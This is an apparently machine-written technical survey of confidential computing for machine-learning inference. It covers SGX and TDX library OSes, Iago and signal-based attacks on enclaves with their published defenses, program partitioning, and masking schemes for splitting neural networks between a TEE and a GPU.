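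Training a small image classifier took roughly four times as long in the enclave as outside it. Adding threads slowed training in the enclave further, with four threads taking nearly twice as long as one.

S3ML combined several enclaves of this kind into one inference service. Each server ran TensorFlow Lite on Occlum in a Kubernetes pod. A separate key service, also in enclaves, checked each server's attestation before giving it a certificate and private key that all the servers shared. A load balancer could therefore send an encrypted request to any of them. Inference took between 1.09 and 3.77 times as long as on ordinary Linux, depending on the model.

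Ma and colleagues also found that enclaves on the same machine slow each other down, because they compete for the EPC and Linux had no mature way to give each one a fixed share. S3ML measured how much paging each model could tolerate, and stopped sending requests to any machine whose paging stayed above 70 percent of that level for five seconds. In one test with heavy competition, the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 36 milliseconds under this method, compared with at least 101 under the best of Kubernetes' standard methods and 815 under the worst. The paging figures come from the untrusted host, but a host that falsified them could only make the service slow or unavailable, which it can do anyway.

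### Splitting a model to fit

InferONNX (2025) is more recent but was tested on an old desktop processor with 128 megabytes of EPC. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis replaced PyTorch and TensorFlow with Tract, a small inference engine that runs models in the ONNX format. Developers can convert models from either framework to ONNX. Tract takes up 46 megabytes and the whole Occlum image 59, which leaves about 41 for the model.

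InferONNX divides a model into partitions that fit in this space. It goes backward through the model's operations, adding up their estimated memory needs, and starts a new partition when the next operation would exceed the limit. Operations that need unusually large amounts of memory get their own partition. To answer a request, the server loads one partition at a time from disk, decrypts it, runs it and passes the output to the next.

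File size poorly predicts how many partitions a model needs. DenseNet121, at 31 megabytes, needed 31 partitions, while Inception V3, at 91 megabytes, needed only 23. The largest model, EfficientNet V2, is 451 megabytes and needed 77.

SGX slowed EfficientNet V2 by a factor of 3.65 when it ran without partitioning, the largest slowdown for any model. This figure seems to apply to models already in memory, because loading and decrypting large models from disk for each request multiplied their running time by another 3.84 to 6.2. Partitioning made EfficientNet V2 about four times faster than loading and running it whole, but it barely sped up the two smallest models.

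The method doesn't help when a single operation needs more memory than the EPC provides. It would also work poorly for language models, because a server with so little memory would have to read and decrypt about 16 gigabytes from disk for every token of an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Language models on server processors

SGX performs much better on servers with a large EPC. In *Fortify Your Foundations*, Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under Gramine 1.7. They used PyTorch with Intel's extension, with 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens. SGX added between 4.6 and 6.6 percent overhead compared with the same machine without protection. The program didn't use the disk or network while computing, so it rarely had to leave the enclave, and most of the remaining overhead came from protecting memory.

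Their tuning advice is mostly about moving less data. Storing weights in 16-bit or 8-bit formats helps, as does a more efficient memory allocator. Intel's extension also uses AMX, a matrix unit built into recent Xeon processors. In a later test on an unprotected machine, Chrapek and colleagues found that vLLM was 50 percent slower than Intel's extension and Hugging Face's library was 100 percent slower. The choice of inference software can therefore affect speed far more than SGX does.

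The low overhead holds only on a single processor. In a server with two, each processor has its own memory and reaches the other's more slowly. SGX presents all of it as a single pool, so a program running on one processor may have its data placed in the other processor's memory. In the later study, SGX overheads on two processors rose to as much as 230 percent. A setting that divides one processor's memory into zones caused a similar problem, raising overhead from about 5 percent to 42 percent. Programs normally avoid such problems by telling Linux where to place their memory, but Gramine either ignores these requests or doesn't support them.

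Running without a GPU can still be cheaper for small workloads. Chrapek and colleagues compared prices using TDX rather than SGX and found that, for Llama 2 7B, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. The CPU's advantage disappeared when the server handled 128 requests at once or when the inputs became long.

### What frameworks expect and don't get

PyTorch's data loader can start several worker processes that return their results through shared memory. According to its November 2023 feature list, Gramine supports shared memory between processes only in a form that the host can read and change. In Gramine, the locks that Linux programs use to coordinate threads work only within a single process. Gramine also lacks memfd_create, which creates files that exist only in memory, and io_uring, a fast interface for disk and network operations. A developer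 can avoid many of these limitations by loading data in the main process and running one process with many threads.

Each thread gets a 256-kilobyte stack by default, and the main thread's stack can't grow as it would on Linux. A program that needs more will crash unless the manifest sets a larger size. Requests for large memory pages, which speed up access to big arrays, succeed but have no effect.

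The most serious gap is GPU support. Programs control a GPU largely through ioctl, a system call that sends a device-specific command to a driver. Gramine blocks these commands by default. To allow one, a developer must make the device visible in the manifest, list the command's numeric code and, if the command passes a data structure, describe the structure's memory layout.

Gramine needs the structure's layout because the structure often contains pointers to other data, and the driver can't follow a pointer into an enclave. Gramine copies each piece to ordinary memory, updates the pointers to refer to the copies, and copies the results back afterwards.

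This lets a command reach the driver but does not protect it. The host can read and change the arguments, both on the way to the driver and on the way back. Gramine's developers leave the application to encrypt or authenticate them with a key it shares with the device. An ordinary GPU has no such key, so running a model on one this way would expose the model's weights and prompts. An enclave can use an ordinary GPU safely only if it disguises the data first, which requires changing how the model runs.

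*SecureInfer* (2025) keeps several kinds of language model layer in SGX and moves other work to a GPU. It passes long inputs through the enclave in chunks to avoid paging.

Other recent work has moved to confidential VMs. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) calls them more suitable for large models because they have more protected memory and run existing software more easily. The memory argument applies to early SGX but much less to current servers, where an 8-billion-parameter model fits easily. Software compatibility and GPU access are better reasons to switch.

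*EnclaveX* (2026) uses SCONE inside a TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H200 GPU in confidential mode. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, SCONE added no measurable overhead compared with the same VM and GPU alone, because it handled only attestation and did not interfere with inference.

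## How can a hostile operating system attack an enclave through the answers it gives?

Ordinary programs trust the kernel's answers. This adds little risk on an ordinary machine, since a malicious kernel could overwrite their memory anyway. A TEE prevents the overwriting, but the program inside still acts on false answers. Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham showed in 2013 that a malicious kernel can exploit this to make a protected program damage itself. They named the technique an Iago attack, after the false adviser in Shakespeare's *Othello*.

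Memory allocation is the standard example, and *A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald et al., 2019) explains how the attack works. Suppose a program in the enclave asks the host for a block of memory to hold incoming data. The host replies with an address inside the program's own stack, which holds its local variables and the addresses to return to when functions end. When the program copies the data there, it overwrites those return addresses. The processor allows this because the enclave is writing to its own memory. If the host also supplied the data, it can influence which code runs next.

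A library OS can prevent this by checking the address against its own record of the enclave's memory. Liu and colleagues found that Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos all check that returned addresses fall inside the enclave. The stack is inside the enclave too, so the library OS must also confirm that the new memory block doesn't overlap anything already in use.

Buffers for exchanging data with the host must be entirely outside the enclave, so they need the opposite check. Intel's development kit has one function that tests whether a buffer is entirely inside the enclave and another that tests whether it is entirely outside. A buffer that straddles the boundary fails both tests. *Guardian* (Antonino, Wołoszyn and Roscoe, 2021) notes that some developers have wrongly assumed that a buffer is outside because it failed the first test.

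### False answers that look valid

Some false answers are plausible on their own, so a range check doesn't catch them. Orenbach, Raveh and colleagues found an example in Graphene-SGX, as Gramine was then called (*Securing Access to Untrusted Services From TEEs with GateKeeper*, 2022). Linux identifies each open file by a number. Graphene-SGX stored each file's integrity tags, which reveal changes to its contents, under the number that the host supplied. If the host gave two files the same number, Graphene-SGX stored the tags in the wrong place.

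Encryption doesn't prevent a malicious host from giving a program false answers. When a program requests a link to an existing file, the host can create a separate file instead. The program reads authentic data from both, but a change to one never appears in the other. The host can also report that a thread has obtained a lock while another thread still holds it, which lets both threads change the same data at once.

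### Pointers, registers and the order of calls

Van Bulck and colleagues reviewed eight open-source enclave runtimes, including Intel's and Microsoft's development kits, Google's Asylo and Graphene-SGX. They found 35 flaws in how these runtimes handle data that crosses the enclave boundary, and used some of them to extract complete cryptographic keys. The work led to many patches and five entries in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. *Ramming Enclave Gates*, a later CCC talk on the same line of research, reported totals of more than 40 flaws and seven CVEs.

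Many of the flaws involve pointers, values that give the address of other data. In *TEEREX*, Cloosters, Rodler and Davi (2020) found such a flaw in a demonstration enclave that Intel wrote for arithmetic on very large numbers. Each number was a structure containing a pointer to its digits. Intel's development kit doesn't check pointers nested inside a structure, and the enclave's code didn't check them either, so the host could make the enclave write a result over any part of its own memory. Intel fixed the example by passing the numbers as text strings, which contain no pointers.

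A pointer to address zero conventionally means "no data", and an ordinary program that follows one crashes. An enclave might keep running instead, because the host controls the memory outside it and can put data at that address. Antonino and colleagues found this flaw in several enclaves. The simplest fix is for the enclave to stop when it receives such a pointer.

Other flaws involve the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. When the host enters an enclave, most registers still contain whatever the host put there. A flag in one of them sets whether copying instructions move forward or backward through memory. If the enclave doesn't reset this flag, its copying can run in the wrong direction and overwrite other data. Another flag makes the processor raise an exception when a program accesses data at certain addresses, which can reveal information about the enclave's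 memory accesses. Current versions of Intel's kit clear both flags on entry, but enclaves built with older versions remain exposed until someone rebuilds them.

The host also chooses when to call an enclave's functions. COIN attacks, which Khandaker and colleagues described in 2020, exploit calls that the developer didn't expect. For example, an enclave may have one function that sets up a session and another that uses it, and SGX doesn't force the host to call them in that order. The enclave has to record its own state and reject calls that don't fit that state. A library OS is probably less exposed than an enclave written with a development kit, because it offers the host only a few calls for starting the program. One of the enclaves built with a kit that Cloosters and colleagues examined offered 207 calls.

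### Exceptions and signals at bad moments

The host can interrupt an enclave at any time. The processor saves the enclave's registers in protected memory and clears them before the host takes over, so the interruption alone is harmless. An enclave that handles exceptions itself is at risk, because the host re-enters it to run a handler before the interrupted code has finished.

*SmashEx* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2021) exploited a short gap in this process. Just after an enclave returns from an outside call, some registers, including the stack pointer, still hold values from the host. SGX cannot postpone exceptions until the enclave has replaced the stack pointer. If one arrives before then, the handler writes its data to an address the host chose. Cui and colleagues used this to read enclave memory and take control of what the enclave ran.

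Cui and colleagues examined 14 runtimes and found 10 vulnerable. Two of the others didn't support exception handling, and the remaining two, Graphene-SGX and Ratel, supported it but weren't exploitable. A runtime can avoid the problem by turning exception handling off, but some programs need it. It can also make its entry code safe to interrupt at every point, but this is hard to get right. Cui and colleagues recommend a hardware change that would let an enclave run such code without interruption.

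*SIGY* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) attacks enclaves through their signal handlers. Linux sends a program a signal when something unusual happens, such as a division by zero, and the program can register a handler to respond. A malicious host can send the signal when nothing has happened, so that the handler runs correctly but at the wrong time.

In one test, a single false signal made a Node.js web server in a SCONE enclave open a debugging connection, through which the researchers extracted the server's private key. They also attacked a classifier trained with a Java statistics library that discarded new data whenever it caught an arithmetic error. Triggering 240 false errors during training raised the classifier's error rate from nearly zero to 66 percent. False signals also reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 97 to 59 percent.

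The ML results are better evidence that the attack is possible than that it is likely. The researchers added the vulnerable handler to the neural network themselves and changed the Java function so that it waited for the false error. The attack on the neural network also added 970 seconds to training, a 54-fold overhead that the network's owner would probably notice. The Node.js attack is more worrying because it used the server's default behavior and needed only one signal.

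| Runtime | SmashEx | SIGY |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's SGX development kit | Vulnerable | Safe on the second version of SGX |
| Microsoft's Open Enclave | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Google's Asylo | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Gramine | Not exploitable (as Graphene-SGX) | Vulnerable, then patched |
| SCONE | Not tested | Vulnerable |
| Occlum | Not tested | Vulnerable to other processes in the same enclave |
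| Mystikos | Not tested | Not vulnerable |
| Fortanix's Rust EDP | Not exploitable | Not vulnerable |

Gramine's patch relies on the second version of SGX, in which the processor records in protected memory whether a real exception caused the enclave to exit. Gramine can compare each signal with that record and discard false ones. This check is enough because Gramine passes on only signals that correspond to hardware exceptions.

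The processor keeps no such record for other signals. A thread can record a signal in protected memory before sending it to another thread in the same enclave, but an enclave can't verify a signal that legitimately comes from outside, such as an administrator's request to reload a configuration file. Sridhara and colleagues conclude that runtimes should disable such signals. For an inference server, restarting the enclave to change its configuration is a reasonable alternative.

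### Tools that search for these flaws

Several research groups have built tools that automatically find flaws at the enclave boundary. Most use symbolic execution, which runs a program with placeholders instead of actual values and works out which inputs would make it take each path. Emilia instead uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs and watches for failures.

| Tool | What it checks | What it found |
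|---|---|---|
| TeeRex | Whether the host can steer an enclave's jumps or memory writes, or make it follow a pointer to address zero | Exploitable flaws in 6 of 7 public enclaves |
| Emilia | Whether false system-call results make an existing program access invalid memory | 9 flaws in the file handling of four programs, in a later comparison by Orenbach and colleagues |
| Guardian | Whether an enclave cleans its registers and accesses outside memory only at permitted stages | Pointer flaws in several enclaves, but no violations in four of Intel's own system enclaves |
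| Pandora | Whether the runtime itself handles the boundary correctly | Logic errors and memory-safety flaws in SGX runtimes |

The six vulnerable enclaves in the TeeRex study included software for fingerprint readers in Dell and Lenovo laptops. All the vendors acknowledged the flaws, and all but one fixed them. The only enclave in which the study found no vulnerability was the one the messaging service Signal used for finding contacts, which had a small, simple interface of seven functions.

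The tools have different limitations. TeeRex starts its analysis at the developer's own functions, so it skips the runtime code that executes before them. Guardian also covers that code, and found that the enclaves from the TeeRex study also failed to clear the two processor flags. However, Guardian needs debugging information that closed-source enclaves usually lack, and it analyzes only one thread at a time. Antonino and colleagues note that passing its checks doesn't guarantee security. None of the enclaves in either study ran PyTorch or TensorFlow, which are much larger than any enclave tested.

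### Testing library OSes from both sides

Most of these tools examine enclaves written with a development kit, but Liu and colleagues built TBouncer to test Gramine, Occlum, Mystikos and Confidential Containers, which run unmodified programs.

One half of TBouncer runs inside the TEE and makes system calls, using tests adapted from the Linux Test Project. The other half runs on the host, where it intercepts the resulting requests and can send back false answers. The two halves coordinate through a shared file. TBouncer compares what the program requested with what reached the host, and what the host returned with what reached the program, so it can find missing checks in both directions. For Confidential Containers, it also injects false data through the virtual devices that connect the guest to the host.

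| Runtime and version | Interfaces exercised | New bugs | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramine 1.5 | 169 of 169 system calls | 1 | 1 |
| Occlum 0.30 | 158 of 163 system calls | 8 | 1 |
| Mystikos 0.13.0 | 179 of 203 system calls | 2 | 0 |
| Confidential Containers 0.11.0 | 248 of 248 system calls and 5 of 5 virtual devices | 1 | 1 |

The coverage figures show which calls TBouncer exercised but not how much of the code behind each call it reached, so they are less reassuring than they look. The bug counts don't rank the runtimes fairly, because Gramine and Mystikos support some functions only partly and the missing features can't have bugs. The study also tested Gramine 1.5, although version 1.9 had been available for a year when the study appeared in July 2026.

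Liu and colleagues sort the problems into six attack vectors: incorrect system-call results, shared memory that the host controls, resource exhaustion, false data from virtual devices, replay of old file contents, and misuse of the orchestrator's interfaces.

Most of the incorrect results came from Occlum. When a program maps a file into memory, Linux fills the space after the end of the file with zeros, but Occlum returned other values. It also let a program make a read-only mapping writable and reported success for some file operations that should have failed. These are mistakes in Occlum's own code, and some of them would occur even with an honest host. They become dangerous when a program's security depends on the correct behavior.

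Gramine's processes can share only unprotected memory, and the semaphores they use to take turns are also stored there. The host could change a semaphore's value and let two processes proceed at once, and Gramine cannot intercept accesses to that memory. Occlum keeps its shared memory inside the enclave, but it sometimes allocated or reported the wrong size.

The resource problems could stop a service but not expose its data. Occlum let two event monitors wait for each other, which caused a deadlock, and set no limit on how deeply a program could nest them. Mystikos could crash when a program exceeded its configured memory.

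TBouncer found that the guest's network driver in Confidential Containers accepted a length from the host without checking it, so a false length could make the driver access memory outside its buffer. Liu and colleagues describe this as a version of the Iago attack for virtual machines, in which the attacker is the hypervisor instead of the kernel.

### Encrypted files and orchestration

Liu and colleagues point out that even when files are encrypted, the host can see which file a program opens, which part it reads and when. Occlum exposes less of this information than Gramine because it runs a file system inside the enclave and caches file operations there.

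Replay is a more serious problem. When Gramine writes to an encrypted file, it caches recent blocks inside the enclave. If the cache fills up, Gramine writes an unfinished version of the file to disk. The host can save that version and return it later, and Gramine accepts it as genuine. In one example, a shortened configuration file for the Redis database lacked the line that requires a password. Occlum had a similar flaw, and both led to CVEs.

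Intel's patch for the encrypted-file library allows a larger cache, so fewer unfinished versions reach the disk. Gramine's developers have considered a similar change. Liu and colleagues find both inadequate because neither rules out partial writes or outdated files. An inference server that only reads its weights never creates unfinished versions of them, but a training job might create unfinished files when it regularly saves its progress.

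The other two systems, Mystikos and Confidential Containers, had different storage problems. Mystikos has one file system that loses changes when the program exits and another that stores files on the host without protection. In Confidential Containers, the host could mount its own storage into the guest and have the guest decrypt a container image there, where the host could read and change the files. The guest can guard against this by checking what the host has mounted and including it in the attestation evidence. Confidential Containers can also attach integrity tags to disk blocks, but the host can return an old block with its old tag. A tree of hashes over the whole disk would detect this, but it would also slow down writes.

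The orchestrator can cause harm without breaking any encryption. Liu and colleagues describe a MySQL database in which each pod uses its assigned number to decide whether it is the leader. A malicious control plane could start two pods with the leader's number, and both would accept changes. The host could also run commands in a pod or read its logs unless an agent policy forbade it. Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos all had errors because they relied on the host for the time.

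According to Liu and colleagues, the developers have fixed, mitigated, discussed or published every example in the paper. A bug that was only discussed may still be unfixed, so anyone who deploys one of these systems should check the status of each bug.

### How well the defenses work

A narrower interface gives the host fewer ways to return false answers, but it requires more code inside the enclave. Orenbach and colleagues counted about 36,000 lines of code in the file system that SGX-LKL uses by default. Even interfaces like SGX-LKL's, which exchange only blocks of data with the host, have had vulnerabilities, so they need careful checks too.

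GateKeeper keeps the wider interface and checks each answer against a 1,226-line model of how a file system should behave. A compiler turns the model into checking code that runs inside the enclave and records the expected state of each file. After a read, for example, the code confirms that the host returned no more bytes than the program requested and none from beyond the end of the file. It would also detect if the host gave two open files the same number.

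The developers tested the model with 21,068 standard file-system tests and found no errors in it. When they added the checks to Graphene-SGX, reading and writing slowed by less than 10 percent and file creation slowed by about 60 percent. The effect on the SQLite database was negligible.

GateKeeper's file-system model works only for a single thread, which rules out many ML programs that load data in parallel. It can't verify the time or anything else that changes outside the enclave's control, and it detects that the host has corrupted a file only when the program reads the file again. Semantic checks are the most promising general defense against Iago attacks, but a production runtime would need a model that supports multiple threads and processes.

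Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many memory errors within a program, but the Rust compiler can't verify a pointer that arrives from the host. Cloosters and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in an enclave that Baidu had written in Rust. Antonino and colleagues found the address-zero flaw in a later version of the same enclave and in three other Rust enclaves. One of the problems that Van Bulck and colleagues reported required a patch to the Rust compiler.

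Rust's checks miss Occlum's semantic errors for another reason. When a program asks where a link points but supplies a buffer of size zero, Linux should return an error, but Occlum returned success. Its code could do this without accessing invalid memory, and the compiler doesn't check whether the result matches Linux's. Linux's documentation and test suites such as the Linux Test Project define the correct behavior, so developers have to run those tests against the library OS to find such errors.

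## Is it safer to move a whole program into the TEE or only part of it?

The answer depends mainly on how much of the program handles secret data. Only a small part of a certificate authority's software touches its private key, so a developer can put that part in an enclave and leave the rest outside. Most of an inference server's code handles prompts, weights or something computed from them, so moving the whole program into the TEE ("lift-and-shift") is usually the better choice.

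Partitioning a program puts less code inside the enclave, where a bug could expose the secret, but it often creates more calls through which the host can supply false data.

### Dividing a program by hand

With Intel's SGX development kit, the developer uses an interface file to list every permitted call between the ordinary part of a program and its enclave library. Outside code uses ecalls (enclave calls) to run functions inside the enclave, and enclave code uses ocalls to call out of it. A tool generates code from this file to copy each call's arguments across the boundary.

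A program that signs certificates might need one ecall, which takes a certificate and returns a signature, and one ocall, which writes to a log. The private key never leaves the enclave, and the outside code uses the network and disk through normal system calls.

Microsoft's Open Enclave works the same way but aims to cover several kinds of hardware. According to Kowalczyk and colleagues, it supports SGX and has preview support for Arm's TrustZone. Liu and colleagues note that developers still have to restructure much of their code to use it.

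The hardest part of splitting a program is usually handling data that code inside and outside the enclave both need. The program has to keep a private copy inside and a public copy outside, and update them together. Shinde, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Binary Compatibility For SGX Enclaves* that keeping two copies breaks locks, because a lock works only if every thread uses the same copy.

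### Glamdring and Panoply

*Glamdring* (Lind, Priebe and colleagues, 2017) automated the division of C programs into parts that run inside and outside the TEE. The developer marks the variables through which secrets enter and leave. Memcached, a server that keeps data in memory for fast access, needed only two marks, one on the client's command and one on the reply.

Glamdring then follows the secret forward through the program to find every function that handles it or anything computed from it. It also works backward from the output to find every function that can affect that output. It puts all of these functions in the enclave and generates the ecalls and ocalls.

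Glamdring's analysis makes assumptions about data outside the enclave, but the host can change that data. For example, if a debugging option is off in the source code and nothing turns it on, the analysis would conclude that the debugging code, which writes out unprotected secrets, can never run. The host could still switch the option on in memory, so Glamdring adds a check inside the enclave that the option is off.

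| Program | What the enclave protects | Share of code inside | Ecalls | Ocalls | Throughput compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | Stored data and client commands | 40% | 41 | 146 | About 0.3 |
| LibreSSL | A certificate authority's private key | 22% | 171 | 613 | 0.6 |
| Digital Bitbox | A bitcoin wallet's keys and commands | 38% | 114 | 51 | 0.7 to 0.8 |

Crossing the TEE boundary is slow, so Glamdring can move a few extra functions inside to avoid frequent crossings. Adding at most four functions to each program raised throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The process also took some manual work. Clients had to encrypt their requests in a new way, and Lind and colleagues compiled LibreSSL without its assembly code because their analysis couldn't process it.

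*PANOPLY* (Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues, 2017) lets the developer divide a program by marking which enclave should run each function. It leaves even the C library outside the enclaves. Enclave code can call 254 functions from POSIX, the standard interface of Unix-like systems, and Panoply passes these calls to the host and checks the replies.

Porting four programs to Panoply required changing an average of 905 lines, ranging from 154 for the H2O web server to 2,685 for the anonymity network Tor. Panoply added about 20,000 lines of trusted code to each program. The average CPU overhead was 24 percent, but the baseline already included the large overhead of creating and destroying enclaves. H2O's throughput was about 30 percent lower than an unprotected server's for 200-byte pages and 74 percent lower for 6-kilobyte pages.

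Dividing a program among several enclaves creates another risk, because the host carries the messages between them. One of the four programs, the database client FreeTDS, uses a second enclave to check certificates. If the host silently dropped the message that sets up this check, the client could accept an invalid certificate. Panoply encrypts and numbers each message and requires an acknowledgment, so the program stops if a message goes missing.

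Liu and colleagues list both projects as inactive. A team that wants to partition a program today would probably have to do it by hand.

### Less trusted code or a shared boundary

The best argument for partitioning is that it limits the damage from bugs in the program itself. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL let attackers read private keys from a server's memory by sending malformed requests. Running the whole server in an enclave would not have helped, because the server itself sent the keys out. The Panoply version of the H2O web server keeps the private key in a separate enclave that offers only key operations, so an attacker exploiting a similar bug in the rest of the server couldn't read it.

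A partitioned program also needs less protected memory. This mattered a great deal on early SGX processors but matters much less on current servers.

Moving a whole program into the TEE, known as lift-and-shift, avoids rewriting it. Tsai, Porter and Vij argue in *Graphene-SGX* that even moderately complex programs, such as the runtime for the statistics language R, need dozens of system calls. Much of the code that makes these calls is unrelated to security but depends on obscure details of Linux's behavior. Developers must either reproduce that behavior or replace the code.

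Moving more code into the enclave can also narrow its interface with the host. Graphene-SGX, now Gramine, needed only 28 kinds of call to the host, which Tsai and colleagues sorted by risk. The enclave could check the host's behavior for 18 of them, 6 had no harmful effects, and 2 could only interrupt service. The last 2, both for access to files and directories, remained open to attack.

Partitioned LibreSSL has 784 ecalls and ocalls, all specific to that program. Its developers have to review these calls without outside help, and again when a new version changes how the program is divided. All Gramine users share one boundary, so they also share the reviews and fixes, although a flaw in it affects all of them.

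Neither approach is clearly faster. In Lind and colleagues' tests, Memcached handled 160,000 requests per second when only part of it ran in the enclave. With the whole program in the enclave, it handled 270,000 to 330,000 on SCONE, which avoids leaving the enclave, and 65,000 to 95,000 on Graphene. The SCONE figures exclude network encryption.

### Looking for a useful division in an inference server

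Glamdring's rule, that anything computed from a secret is also secret, can be applied by hand to a typical inference server.

| Part of the server | What it handles | Could it run outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Network sockets | Encrypted requests and answers | Yes |
| Decryption and parsing of requests | Prompts | No |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbers and back | Prompts and answers | No |
| Scheduler that groups requests | Tokens and their number | Only if redesigned to see lengths alone |
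| Download of encrypted weights | Encrypted files | Yes |
| Decryption and loading of weights | Weights and their key | No |
| Model computation and KV cache | Weights, prompts and answers | Not without disguising the data |
| Health checks | Normally nothing secret | Yes |

PyTorch or a similar framework must stay inside the TEE, and it is probably most of the code. The parts that could run outside are small, and a library OS already leaves the sockets and encrypted storage to the host.

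Of the programs that Lind and colleagues tested, Memcached is the most comparable to an inference server. The 40 percent figure includes a separate library for handling network events, most of which stayed outside the TEE. In Memcached's own code, 87 percent of the functions had to go inside. An inference server would probably be similar, because its main purpose is to handle secret data.

Using public weights would not help much, because the same functions also process the prompts. Chrapek and colleagues note that companies running an unmodified public model must still keep users' data confidential. Many companies also add passages from internal documents to each prompt, which makes the prompts more sensitive.

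One useful division is to keep the private key for the server's encrypted connections in its own small enclave, as Panoply did for H2O. A bug in the server could still leak prompts, but not the key, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Isolating the key that decrypts the weights would achieve less, because the main enclave holds the decrypted weights.

A developer who wants to use an ordinary GPU has to divide the model's arithmetic instead of the program's functions.

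### Gramine as the kernel of a confidential VM

*Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between running a library OS in an enclave and running Linux in a confidential VM. It replaces the VM's Linux kernel with the Gramine library OS. It reuses about 40,000 lines of Gramine's code and adds a 17,000-line platform layer for TDX, which manages memory, schedules threads and handles interrupts.

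Gramine-TDX protects Gramine from the program it runs by keeping Gramine in the processor's kernel mode and the program in user mode, as on an ordinary computer. In an SGX enclave, the two share memory with no barrier between them.

Gramine-TDX stays small because it leaves the file system and network software on the host. Three simple drivers pass file, network and console requests through shared memory. The manifest protects files as it does on SGX, but the program has to encrypt its own network traffic.

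While the program runs, the host can reach it only through five message queues, three memory regions that control devices, and one interrupt for device messages. Each of these channels is safe only if Gramine checks it correctly, so Kuvaiskii and colleagues overstate their case when they write at one point that an attacker has no attack surface to exploit.

Gramine-TDX runs only one process, so it can't run a server that starts separate worker processes. It also can't use a GPU. Its simple drivers are slow, with file copying at 5 to 6 percent of normal speed and Memcached at about 5 percent of its normal throughput.

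Running models on the CPU worked much better, because the computation rarely involves the host. Kuvaiskii and colleagues tested PyTorch, TensorFlow, Intel's OpenVINO and candle, a small Rust framework. The average overhead was below 10 percent, but with more threads it reached 24 percent for PyTorch and 87 percent for candle, although candle ran no faster on Linux in a TDX VM.

Gramine-TDX could therefore suit a single-process server that runs a modest model on a CPU, but loading a large model from disk would be slow.

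### How the sizes compare

In the table below, the line counts for Memcached come from Lind and colleagues, and the figures for kernels come from Kuvaiskii and colleagues.

| Configuration | Trusted lines | What the count includes | Boundary with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached, partitioned by Glamdring | 42,800 | Part of Memcached, generated code and Intel's development kit | 41 ecalls and 146 ocalls |
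| Memcached on SCONE | 149,298 | Memcached, a C library and network encryption | Not reported |
| Memcached on Graphene-SGX | 746,716 | Memcached, Graphene and Intel's development kit | 28 kinds of call, by Tsai and colleagues' count |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | Kernel only | 177 inputs |
| Linux trimmed for Amazon's Firecracker VMs | 1,067,000 | Kernel only | 911 inputs |
| Linux configured for TDX | 2,046,000 | Kernel only | 1,098 inputs |

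An input here is a place in the kernel's code that reads data from the host. Kuvaiskii and colleagues counted inputs with an automatic tool that can miss some and count places that aren't inputs. The number of calls is not directly comparable to the number of inputs, because several inputs may read the reply to one call.

Kowalczyk and colleagues describe Gramine-TDX as having an order of magnitude less trusted code and an order of magnitude fewer inputs than Linux. The published counts show about 36 times fewer lines of code than Linux configured for TDX, but only 6 times fewer inputs.

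A single bad input can be enough for an attack. In the Heckler attack, a malicious host sends a confidential VM an old type of interrupt that Linux mistakes for a system call, which can give the attacker complete control of the VM. Linux's developers have fixed this, and Gramine-TDX ignores that interrupt.

### Why line counts are a poor measure of risk

Line counts for the same software can differ greatly. Tsai and colleagues put Graphene at 53,000 lines without a C library, while Lind and colleagues counted 693,221. Panoply's developers counted 1.33 million, including 1.16 million in the C library. Without that library and Intel's development kit, their count is about 50,000, close to Tsai and colleagues' figure.

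Panoply's developers concluded that their system adds about 100 times less trusted code than Graphene. Most of the difference comes from leaving the C library outside the TEE, which also lets the host control the results of the 254 POSIX functions. Without the C library in either count, Panoply has 20,000 lines of trusted code and Graphene has 53,000.

The kernel counts also leave out much of what a user has to trust, including the VM's firmware, Intel's TDX module, PyTorch and the server. Replacing Linux with Gramine-TDX therefore doesn't fix a bug in how the server parses a prompt.

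Lind and colleagues cite studies in which the number of bugs grows with the amount of code, so a line count is a reasonable first estimate of risk, but the code's exposure to the host also matters. Old, heavily used code that never handles the host's data is probably less risky than new code that parses the host's messages. Kuvaiskii and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 lines of Gramine-TDX are potentially vulnerable to the host, so a security review should start there.

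## How can a neural network be split between a TEE and an untrusted GPU?

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which GPUs do far faster than CPUs. *SpliTEE* found that a GPU ran language-model inference 10 to 27 times faster than a CPU running an Intel TDX confidential VM. Most of this gap comes from the CPU itself, since Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX slows a CPU only slightly.

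In a split network, the TEE sends the matrix multiplications to a GPU that the host controls, so it has to disguise the data first. In the SpliTEE experiments, an attack model given the undisguised intermediate values reconstructed prompts with almost 80 percent accuracy.

The TEE can hide its input x from the GPU because matrix multiplication is linear. For any linear function f, f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), so the TEE can add random numbers r to x, let the GPU compute f(x + r), and subtract f(r) from the result to get f(x).

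This masking fails for non-linear functions. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is −3 and the mask is 5, the GPU would return 2, and subtracting ReLU(5) would give −3 instead of the correct answer, 0. Non-linear steps therefore usually stay in the TEE. They require little computation, about 1.5 percent of the total in the image classifier VGG16.

In a language model, the multiplications by fixed weight matrices can run on the GPU. SpliTEE keeps the rest inside the TEE, including normalization, the activation functions and the step in which attention compares tokens with one another.

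### Three separate goals

Papers on splitting often use the word "secure" for different things. A scheme may try to achieve any of three goals:

- **Input privacy:** the GPU's operator can't learn the user's prompt or image.
- **Weight confidentiality:** the GPU's operator can't copy the model.
- **Integrity:** the TEE notices if the GPU returns a wrong answer.

The goals that matter depend on who owns the model and who controls the GPU. A cloud company that serves its own model already knows the weights, so its users mainly need input privacy. On a phone or a customer's server, the person who controls the GPU also supplies the input, and the model's owner wants to protect the weights.

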